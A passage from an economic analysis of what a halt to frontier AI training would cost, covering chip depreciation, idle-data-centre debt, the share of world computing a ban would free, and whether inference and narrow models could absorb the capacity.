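A switched-off chip hardly wears out, but its owner loses income in the months when it could have earned the most. Zeoli estimates the earnings of an Nvidia H100 chip bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If rented out 70% of the time at market prices, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli expects about $12,000 in each of the next three. If the owner had left the chip idle for the first two years, they would have lost $50,300, about half of the six-year total, and could have made up only part of that by running it for longer at the end. The early earnings were unusually high because AI chips were scarce in 2023, so the owner of a chip bought today might not lose as much.

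A halt would be more expensive for AI data centers than a similar pause would be in older industries, because their equipment has a shorter useful life. Fortune (2026) reports a comparison with steel mills and railways, which owners wrote off over 40 to 45 years. A two-year halt takes up 5% of a 40-year life but 40% of a five-year one.

How long the chips will last is disputed, even among their owners. Server owners used to assume three or four years and now assume five or six (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks two or three years is more realistic and estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replies that its customers use four to six years because that is how long they find the chips useful, according to the National Law Review.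 In early 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate.

Cooper thinks the longer estimated lives are probably reasonable. Companies use similar machines in different ways, and a company that overestimates how long its machines will last has to record the loss later. Amazon took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

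The evidence on wear supports the longer estimates. Zeoli cites replacement records from a research cluster in Illinois that imply yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 chips and 0.82% for the newer H100s. The cluster replaced only six cards in all, so these rates are imprecise. Sridharan (2026) writes in *Beware the Debt-Fuelled AI Boom* that training burns chips out in two to three years, but the rates would have to be many times higher for most of a fleet to wear out even in three years. Google kept renting out one type of Nvidia chip until nine years after its launch.

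However, a working chip can be economically obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less, as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. The A100 has lost much of its earning power but is not yet obsolete. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running one cost only about $0.40 an hour, according to Zeoli, so owners still had good reason to do so.

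At 8% interest, the example campus costs $13.5 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7.8 billion if it lasts seven. The owner's payments to its lenders are the same in both cases, so the choice of accounting life can't by itself cause a default. Default depends on the loan terms and on what the machines can earn. Lenders have been cautious about those earnings and usually want their money back within three to five years, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. To reassure them, Nvidia has said it may guarantee part of the chips' later value in some deals, for up to 25% of a project, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026).

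A halt could slow the hardware's loss of value. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* warns that older chips can lose value quickly when Nvidia or its rival AMD releases a new generation. If developers bought fewer new chips during a halt, the old ones would face less competition. If the campus's $30 billion of hardware lost 18% of its value a year, the rate at which A100 rents fell, it would be worth about $20 billion after two years. If the halt cut that rate in half, the hardware would be worth about $25 billion, or nearly $5 billion more.

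That benefit is far from certain, because a halt would also reduce demand for existing chips, and rents depend on demand as well as age. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, as customers competed for scarce capacity. A halt might push rents down even if nobody bought new chips. Companies might also keep buying new chips for inference, since newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A short pause at one developer would change little, because everyone else would keep buying. The benefit would be largest in a long, broad halt in which inference kept growing and few new chips arrived.

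### Is idle cost a reason to resume training?

The cost of idle machines is a reason to use them, but it doesn't favor training over any other use. The owner bears depreciation and interest whatever the machines do, so it gains from any work that earns more than the extra cost of running them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) makes this point in *The Second Contract* about computing capacity whose first contract has ended: "Any margin over the cost of keeping it running beats leaving it dark." Some borrowers have little alternative to using their machines, because the loan agreements of the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale don't let them sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business.

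Work would not have to pay much to cover the electricity. Foxconn's campus holds 3,557 racks, and each Vera Rubin rack normally has 72 chips, so its annual power bill of $1.3 billion comes to about $0.58 per chip per hour. Staff and maintenance would add something, but work that paid $1 per chip per hour would probably still leave some money to put toward the debt.

The example campus can show how this affects the pressure to end a halt. Suppose it would earn $12 billion a year after running costs if its tenants could train frontier models, and $7 billion from the work that a halt still allowed. (Both figures are invented.)

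| $ billions a year | Earnings after running costs | Profit after depreciation and 8% interest | Cash left after debt payments at 8% | Cash left after debt payments at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training allowed | 12.0 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Other work only | 7.0 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Idle | 0 | −9.5 | −6.9 | −8.8 |

An owner with idle machines would gain $7 billion a year by switching them to work the halt already permits. Ending the halt would then add another $5 billion. Citing the full $9.5 billion idle cost as the price of the halt would overstate what the owner could gain from ending it, because the owner would still pay most of that cost afterward.

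Debt can still give the owner an urgent reason to want training to resume. At 8% interest, the permitted work earns just enough to cover the payments to lenders, even though the owner reports a loss. At 15%, it falls $1.8 billion short, and an owner without other money would eventually default unless training resumed.

The machines would still work after a default. If someone bought the campus for half its original cost and financed the purchase the same way at 8%, the yearly payments would be about $3.5 billion. The new owner could cover them with the $7 billion from permitted work. The old owner's shareholders, and probably its lenders, would take the loss.

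## How much computing would a halt take out of use?

A halt that banned only final training runs would free at most about 5% of the world's AI computing from its current work. A ban on all research toward frontier models might free 20% to 30%. Some of the freed machines could be used for inference or narrow models instead of standing idle.

### What a ban could cover

The narrowest halt would forbid only final training runs. Developers could keep running experiments, prepare their next model in detail, and wait. A broader halt would forbid all research computing for frontier models.

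The broadest halt would also forbid some inference, because a trained model can write training data for its successor or run experiments as an agent. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as saying that using AI to improve AI in this way is the core of the company's business plan.

Training and inference overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts at a task is inference. One company's inference can also become another's training data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, and they treat this as a way of learning from a more advanced competitor. Anthropic's computers were doing ordinary inference when they produced those exchanges.

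### How much research computing goes to final runs

Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, according to the 2024 estimate. In March 2026, Denain and Wu added figures of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had just published their accounts to sell shares.

Developers rarely publish the cost of a final training run, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They divided the number of operations by the speed that chips achieve in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2.25 an hour, the 640 chip-years used to train gpt-oss-120B would cost about $13 million. For the two Chinese companies, they compared each company's total for all released models with its spending on research computing one quarter earlier, because developers pay for computing some months before releasing a model.

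The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the research total still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's research total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its share may be a little too high. None of the figures covers spending after September 2025.

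Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Spending is still the better guide to how much computing a halt would take out of use, because a chip that one developer has reserved is unavailable to others even when idle.

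Final runs use computing unevenly over the year, which a yearly average doesn't show. If a developer put 15% of a year's research computing into one run, and used all its research chips at once, the run would last about eight weeks. A ban that began in those weeks would interrupt work on every research chip the developer had. But its researchers could soon return the chips to experiments, so a ban on final runs alone would probably leave few machines idle for long.

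### Research and inference

OpenAI used half of its computing for research in 2025, at a cost of about $8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' share prospectuses.

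| Developer and period | Research computing | Research plus inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $6.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8bn | $16.3bn | 49% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $6.8bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $180m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $192m | 95% |

The two Chinese companies had few paying customers relative to their research, so their shares say little about OpenAI or Anthropic.

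Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, while research cost more than $4.5 billion and possibly around $6 billion.

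Inference made up about 40% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, so inference's share seems to have fallen since then, even though revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI worked out the 2025 inference figure from a reported profit margin, and that figure may include other costs of serving customers.

On this evidence, the largest American developers probably spend between 50% and 70% of their computing on research.

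### The developers' share of the world's computing

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading developers had at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). The estimates are in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, in millions | 90% range | Main evidence |
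|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for data center power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly the company's statements about its two Memphis sites |

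The best estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world's computing depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but owners need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be around half. The actual share would be a little lower, because slower installation would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half.

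Their share has probably grown since. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the running chips at the end of 2025, assuming the three-month delay. Epoch AI expected each of them to roughly quadruple its computing in 2026, while the world's stock roughly tripled. That would bring their combined share to about 24% by the end of 2026. If the other three companies' computing grew as fast as the world's stock, all five would have about 44%.

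The same halt would therefore free a larger share of the world's computing each year it was delayed. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers began with 20% of the world's computing and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would use about 80% within five years. It calls this a naive illustration, and chip production might not keep up.

The five-company total also doesn't exactly match what a halt would cover. It leaves out the Chinese developers and any frontier work that Microsoft and Amazon do themselves, but it includes some of DeepMind's and Meta's basic research, which a halt on frontier models might allow.

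### The three bans compared

Suppose the leading developers have 45% of the world's AI computing, use 70% of that for research, and put 15% of their research computing into final training runs. Research on frontier models then takes 45% × 70%, or 31.5%, of the world's AI computing. Final training runs take 15% of that, or 4.7% of the world's AI computing.

The effect of the broadest ban is harder to estimate, because developers already count much of the inference that feeds research as research computing. If the ban also stopped a fifth of what they count as ordinary inference, it would free another 2.7% of the world's computing. Even a ban on all of the developers' inference would free only another 13.5%.

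The last column of the table assumes lower figures: the developers have 38% of the world's computing, half of that goes to research, and final runs take 10% of the research computing.

| What the halt bans | Share of the developers' computing | Share of the world's computing | World share on lower assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10.5% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| All frontier research | 70% | 31.5% | 19% |
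| All frontier research and a fifth of other inference | 76% | 34.2% | 22.8% |

How much computing a halt would take out of use depends far more on whether it bans only final training runs or all research than on any uncertainty in the data. That choice changes the amount by a factor of seven to ten, while using the lower assumptions instead of the higher ones cuts the effect of a research ban by about 40%.

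These percentages allow a rough estimate of what idle chips would cost. At the end of 2025, 31.5% of the world's running chips came to about 5 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74 million in 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and at that ratio 5 million would need about 5.5 gigawatts. The example campus in the previous section cost $9.5 billion a year per gigawatt while idle, so if all the freed machines stood idle, they would cost their owners about $50 billion a year. A ban on final runs alone would free less than one gigawatt, at a cost of about $8 billion a year. Both sums would be larger today, because owners have installed many more chips since.

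### Why a developer would be hit harder

A ban could free 70% of a developer's computing while freeing less than a third of the world's. The rest of the world's AI computing is mostly used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and its users would notice a halt mainly through the price of computing.

During a halt, a developer could still sell its existing models, and it would have more cash in the short run if it could stop paying for research chips. Anthropic mostly can't stop paying, because about 70% of the value of its seven large computing contracts is non-cancelable (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

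Google and Meta have more room to adjust. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses a little under half of Google's running chips for research and inference combined. Meta's AI lab probably uses about half of Meta's chips. Both companies already run large businesses on similar chips.

The effect on companies that rent out data centers would be just as uneven. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. A research ban could leave a campus like that much less used, while a data center that serves hundreds of ordinary businesses stayed full.

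### Why planned data centers are more exposed

Suppose a developer has 100 machines, 70 for research and 30 for inference. It plans to have 300 in two years, 210 for research and 90 for inference. If a halt bans research and inference grows as planned, the developer will need only 90 machines in two years. It already has 100, so it won't need any of the 200 it planned to add.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale worldwide. Suppose the world's computing was going to grow from 100 units to 300 in two years, with frontier research taking 31.5% throughout. A ban on that research would reduce the amount needed at the end of the two years to about 206 units. Owners would have to add 106 units instead of 200, so a 31.5% fall in demand would remove 47% of the planned expansion. The cut would be larger if inference grew more slowly because companies had no better models to sell.

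OpenAI expected to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, about 84% of it was not yet running at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has also committed to much more computing than it uses. Sacra, which researches technology companies, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend a little under $40 billion a year. Its scheduled computing payments from late 2027 to 2030 average about three times that annual amount.

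Owners can still avoid much of the cost of a planned data center, so they would be more likely to cancel it than to finish it and leave it empty. Some might instead finish a new site and close an older, less efficient one.

Anthropic's suppliers have so far paid for nearly all of its machines, but Forlini reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers. In some cases it will also buy the chips for sites that other companies operate, according to Tully. If a halt began after it bought those chips, Anthropic would bear the sunk cost.

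## Could inference and narrow models use the computing instead?

Most of the machines that a halt would free could run existing AI models, and customers would probably put that capacity to use within a year or so. Until then, the owners would earn less per machine because so much capacity would reach the market at once. Narrow models could use some of it, but few have customers who could pay for computing on this scale.

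### Which training clusters can serve customers

When a language model answers a request, the chips first process the whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so their calculation speed limits how fast they can do it. They then write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They have to read the model's weights from memory again for every token, so the speed of this step is limited by memory speed.

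Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that anyone can download. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips reads its memory at 576 terabytes a second, so it can read them all in about 0.9 milliseconds. Doing that for a single user would leave most of the rack's computing capacity unused, so the rack serves hundreds of people at once and reads the weights once for all of them. With 8,000-token prompts, it reaches its highest output at around 870 users. After adjusting its calculations to fit 111 real tests, Epoch AI estimated that one rack could write about 400,000 tokens a second.

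Developers use racks of Nvidia's GB200 and newer GB300 chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so the newest training clusters would need little change to serve customers. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing.

Older chips are less suited to long tasks, because the memory that holds the model must also hold each user's conversation. By Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of 128,000 tokens with Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 31 such conversations once the model is loaded, or four per chip. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,900, or 40 per chip. H100s could still serve smaller models and shorter requests.

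Inference needs fast links only within the group of chips that runs one copy of the model, so a cluster that is bad at training can still be useful. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic rented SpaceX's first Memphis data center, which SpaceX had struggled to use for its own Grok models. The data center had slow connections to SpaceX's other sites, an aging network and several generations of chips.

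Distance from customers adds little delay to inference. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometers through optical fiber and back. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, or one every 29 milliseconds, so the round trip delays each request by about half the time it takes to generate one token at that speed. An agent that makes hundreds of short requests in a row would lose a few seconds.

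A converted campus can also keep its grid connection and cooling. It might need more backup power, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage, but a customer in the middle of a task may not wait.

### China's empty data centers

Many Chinese owners tried and failed to find other uses for data centers built for AI training, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review (2025). At the height of the boom, an Nvidia H100 chip could sell for $28,000 on China's black market, but by early 2025 demand had collapsed.

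Chen's sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Chinese news outlets had estimated that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was unused. That figure is uncertain, and Márquez's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack* gives the share in the same reporting as "over half." EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* counts more than 500 data center projects launched in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating.

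Part of the problem was technical. Márquez writes that many of the centers were designed for pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, and weren't well prepared for inference. EMARKETER adds that builders chose remote areas for cheap power, but these were too far from cities to give customers there the quick responses they wanted. Many owners also had no experience in the business and no customers lined up. China's large technology companies used their own data centers, and smaller firms preferred to pay by the request for someone else's model. The reporting doesn't separate these causes, so we can't tell from it how many of the centers would have been fully used under a competent operator.

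Sixth Tone argued that the centers "aren't necessarily a sunk cost" and reported that China's state planning agency wanted at least 60% of the country's data centers in use by year-end. Computing has since become harder for Chinese companies to get. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that Nvidia now requires at least 51% of the service under new overseas cloud contracts to go to customers outside China. This shortage should have helped Chinese owners of usable chips, but it is unclear whether it has filled the remote sites.

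Owners of American frontier campuses would start from a better position than the Chinese owners, with experienced operators, recent chips and tenants that already serve hundreds of millions of people. But they too would all be looking for new work for their chips at the same time.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

For most of 2026, customers wanted more inference than the industry could supply. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an article from the spring, reported that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, quadrupled between January and March. Anthropic discouraged heavy use at peak hours. Amazon said a lack of capacity had limited its growth, and OpenAI dropped its video-generation model.

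Agents account for much of the demand because they read long documents and work through many steps for each task. Epoch AI calculated in May that software engineers who used AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply about 20 billion a second for short requests, but only about 500 million for requests with 128,000-token prompts. So the shortage was likely to be worst for long agent tasks, which older H100s also handle least well.

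A halt would eliminate some of the growth in agent use. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a ban on frontier research would stop much of that work.

The market for rented chips weakened in late November. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for about $5 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply." Brokers said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed, according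 to the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

In completed deals, the H200's rental price dropped 16% in 12 days, to $6.53 an hour, and the newer B300's dropped 24% from its mid-October high, to $10.87, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. But the B200 had recovered to $9.52 by November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even at $6.53, an H200 cost far more than the $2.35 an hour that customers had paid in March for the older H100 on one-year contracts.

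Anthropic gave up 50,000 chips, about 1% of what a research ban would have freed at the end of 2025. The drop in rents around that time doesn't show that a halt would crash the market, because rents had begun to fall before the news and there were other causes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points to new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips, which could leave more for everyone else. SpaceX was also about to install a large number of newer chips. The episode does show that rents can drop by a tenth or more within weeks when buyers think a shortage is ending.

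A halt may hit rents hardest for large clusters with fast links between chips. Elon Musk said that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in saying this. If he is right, some customers pay extra for fast links among thousands of chips. Large-scale training is the main reason to want those links, so the clusters' owners would probably lose that premium in a halt.

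### What half as much capacity again would do to prices

A ban on all frontier research would free up to about 31.5% of the world's AI computing. If every freed machine switched to permitted work, the capacity for that work would grow by 46%, from 68.5% of the total to 100%. Owners would have to lower their prices to sell all that capacity.

The size of the price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. A 1% price cut leads customers to buy about 2% more if the elasticity is 2, but only about 0.5% more if it is 0.5. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, the quantity customers buy is Q = k × P^(−ε), where P is the price and k reflects how much they want the product.

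Suppose capacity rises by half, k stays the same and owners keep every machine busy. Q must then rise by a factor of 1.5, so the price must change by a factor of 1.5^(−1/ε). Revenue is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5^(−1/ε) = 1.5^(1 − 1/ε).

| Elasticity | Price of inference | Revenue from inference | Income from all machines, compared with before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
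| 0.5 | −56% | −33% | −56% |
| 1 | −33% | No change | −33% |
| 1.1 | −31% | +4% | −31% |
| 2 | −18% | +22% | −18% |

The last column is the one that matters to owners. Before the halt, developers paid for the research machines as well. Afterward, inference has to support all of them, so if each machine earned the same rent before, the owners' total income falls by as much as the price does. (Developers with take-or-pay commitments would bear that loss themselves.)

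At an elasticity of 1, owners as a group would earn no more from converting the freed machines than from leaving them switched off, and at 0.5 they would earn less. Each owner would convert its machines anyway, because the converted machines would earn something and no single owner has much effect on the market price.

### How strongly customers respond to price

Published estimates of how demand responds to price mostly use data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mainly software developers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run price elasticities "just above one." They compared companies that sell access to the same freely available model at different prices, so their estimate includes customers who only switched sellers. They expect the elasticity for the whole market to be lower. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi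 found an elasticity of almost exactly one and concluded that price competition on OpenRouter is zero-sum.

A larger test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its three new GPT-5.6 models on OpenRouter. For most of the 19-day program, customers paid 60% less for Terra, the mid-range model, and 90% less for Luna, the cheapest. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), part of the discount was a permanent cut in list prices, which OpenAI attributed to more efficient systems. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. That implies price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, so customers spent more in total on both models. Use of Sol, the third model, which launched on the same day and stayed at full price, grew by only 11%.

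These elasticities are too high to apply to a halt. About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. If every seller cut its prices at once, none could grow by taking customers from the others.

People may respond more to lower prices over time, as they find new uses and build software around cheap models. Use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher in the six days after the program than during it, even though the extra discount had ended. Demirer and colleagues say their short-run estimates don't rule out a larger response over several years. An elasticity of around 1, or slightly below, seems a reasonable guess for the first months of a halt, with a higher elasticity later.

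The growth of demand could matter more than the elasticity. Epoch AI estimated in May that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued through a halt, demand would absorb a one-time 50% increase in capacity in about four and a half months. Epoch AI has since reported that capacity for agent tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, absorbing the increase would take about six months.

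Those trends probably wouldn't both continue. Token use grew so fast partly because models were improving and getting cheaper. If demand grew only threefold a year while chips kept arriving at the old pace, the surplus would grow until owners cut their orders. If owners stopped adding chips, demand would absorb the surplus in about seven months, even if it only doubled each year.

### Would frozen models lose their premium?

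Developers charge the most for their newest models. According to the investor Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its previous top model. Within a week, OpenAI had cut the price of Luna to $1.20. Customers also switch to new models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on sale that February. If developers couldn't release new models, the prices of today's best models might soon fall to those of older ones.

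That would be a serious problem for a company that halted alone, because its rivals would pass it. It would also be a problem if the halt covered only the United States. Epoch AI found in October that the best freely downloadable model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models at cybersecurity tasks. If Chinese developers kept training at the same pace, they could erase much of the American companies' lead within a year.

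A worldwide halt would also stop competitors from training better models, so existing models would not lose their price premium to newer ones. Some customers might spend more, since they could build a product around one model without expecting to replace it in a few months. Much of the market already uses models well short of the best. whoisnnamdi found that even at the 90th percentile, tokens on OpenRouter came from a model well below the most capable one available.

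The reply is right about the gap between models, but their prices could still fall. Every developer would have spare machines, and the leading companies' models are similar enough to compete for the same customers. Owners of freed chips could also start selling access to free models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version of the OpenRouter research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that these cost about 90% less than comparable closed models. So far, though, free models haven't won most of the market. Tunguz (2025) reports that their share of OpenRouter use stayed at around 22% to 25% over a year, even though they were 10 to 100 times cheaper.

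A halt would also end the new demand that new abilities create. A company that can't yet trust a model to do its accounts will not buy more tokens for accounting just because they cost a third less. The evidence on this point is weak. Total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped when a major model came out, but the steady growth between releases may have depended on customers expecting better models.

### How much narrow models could use

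Training scientific models would use only a small part of the freed computing. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 640,000 per gigawatt. If training achieved 40% of the H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, one gigawatt of computing could perform 640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 22 training runs of 10²⁴ operations.

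OpenAI's fleet had more computing per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and that ratio would allow about 32 runs a day. At 25% of peak speed, the two figures fall to 14 and 20 runs a day. A common rule of thumb of 30 runs a day is therefore achievable only with newer chips and efficient training.

Training ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which is large for a scientific model. Suppose experiments for each such model used nine times as much computing as its final training run, roughly the ratio at frontier developers. One gigawatt could then produce 500 to 1,200 such models a year. A research ban would have freed about 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 3,000 to 6,000 a year.

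Few laboratories have the data or the staff for such projects, which would also need funding. At $2.25 an hour for each H100 equivalent, using a full gigawatt of computing capacity would cost between $13 billion and $18 billion a year.

Larger uses include image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems, which Epoch AI lists among the work that already takes up much of the world's AI computing.

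**Recommendation systems** are the most promising use, because the companies that run them already earn a lot from them. Meta's AI lab has half of the company's chips. If 50% to 70% of that half goes to research, a ban would let Meta give its recommendation systems 50% to 70% more computing. But each increase would probably improve the recommendations less than the one before. Meta would also use its own freed chips before renting anyone else's, so this use would help Meta and Google far more than it would help CoreWeave, which rents out its chips.

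**Video generation** takes a lot of computing per user, and OpenAI dropped it during a computing shortage. It might come back if chips were cheap, but OpenAI's decision suggests that it may not bring in enough revenue to cover more than a low price for computing.

**Robotics and simulation** could grow for years. Developers can first train robots in simulated rooms, which takes many chips but few physical robots. The most capable robot models also handle language and multi-step planning, so a halt might forbid improving them. Many simulations of physical systems, such as aircraft or the climate, use 64-bit arithmetic, which is comparatively slow on recent AI chips. Engineers would have to rewrite some of that software or replace the simulations with trained models.

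**Safety research** is the use most closely tied to the purpose of a halt. Researchers could run existing models millions of times to look for dangerous behavior, or study how the models work internally. A fifth of the 5.5 gigawatts would power machines that cost their owners about $10 billion a year. Such research brings in little revenue, so governments or the developers would have to fund it. The rules would also have to let researchers train some models, because many safety methods change how a model learns.

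Most of these uses would take months or years to grow, so inference from existing models would have to use most of the freed machines in the first months of a halt. That would also keep the machines ready for anyone who broke the halt.

### Which investors would get relief

| Who has money at risk | Relief from converting machines | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords and power suppliers | Full for occupied sites, absent for canceled ones | Tenants staying solvent |
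| Lenders with first claim on the machines | Full if rents fall moderately | How soon demand catches up |
| Hyperscalers' shareholders | Partial | Other customers and their own services |
| Neoclouds' shareholders | Partial, or absent if contracts end early | Contracts with strong customers |
| Developers' shareholders | Partial | Selling far more inference |
| Chipmakers' shareholders | Absent at first | Demand outgrowing the machines already built |

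Lenders can get all their money back even when shareholders lose most of theirs. In the earlier example of a loan guaranteed by Nvidia, the rent could fall 41%, from $4.00 an hour to $2.36, before the neocloud had trouble paying its lenders. If rents fell in line with the price of inference and demand didn't grow, the neocloud could make its payments at any elasticity above about 0.77. At an elasticity of 1, the rent would be $2.67, and almost all of that would go to lenders and running costs.

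Developers would have the most extra inference capacity to sell. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 1.5 times as much on research computing as on serving customers, so moving all its research computing to inference would multiply its capacity to serve customers by at least 2.5. It would need to sell much of that extra output to justify the rent, while OpenAI and Google were trying to do the same. It can give up some machines when leases end, as it did with the H200s, but most of its commitments run for years.

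Chipmakers would gain least, because each converted machine would replace a new one that someone would otherwise have ordered. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, the industry normally takes four months to increase inference capacity by half. With the converted machines, chipmakers' customers could skip four months of orders and still serve everyone they had planned to. They would also cancel orders because research had stopped. Until the old machines were fully used, Nvidia and Broadcom would sell only to customers who wanted more efficient chips.

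## What would a halt do to share prices, credit and growth?

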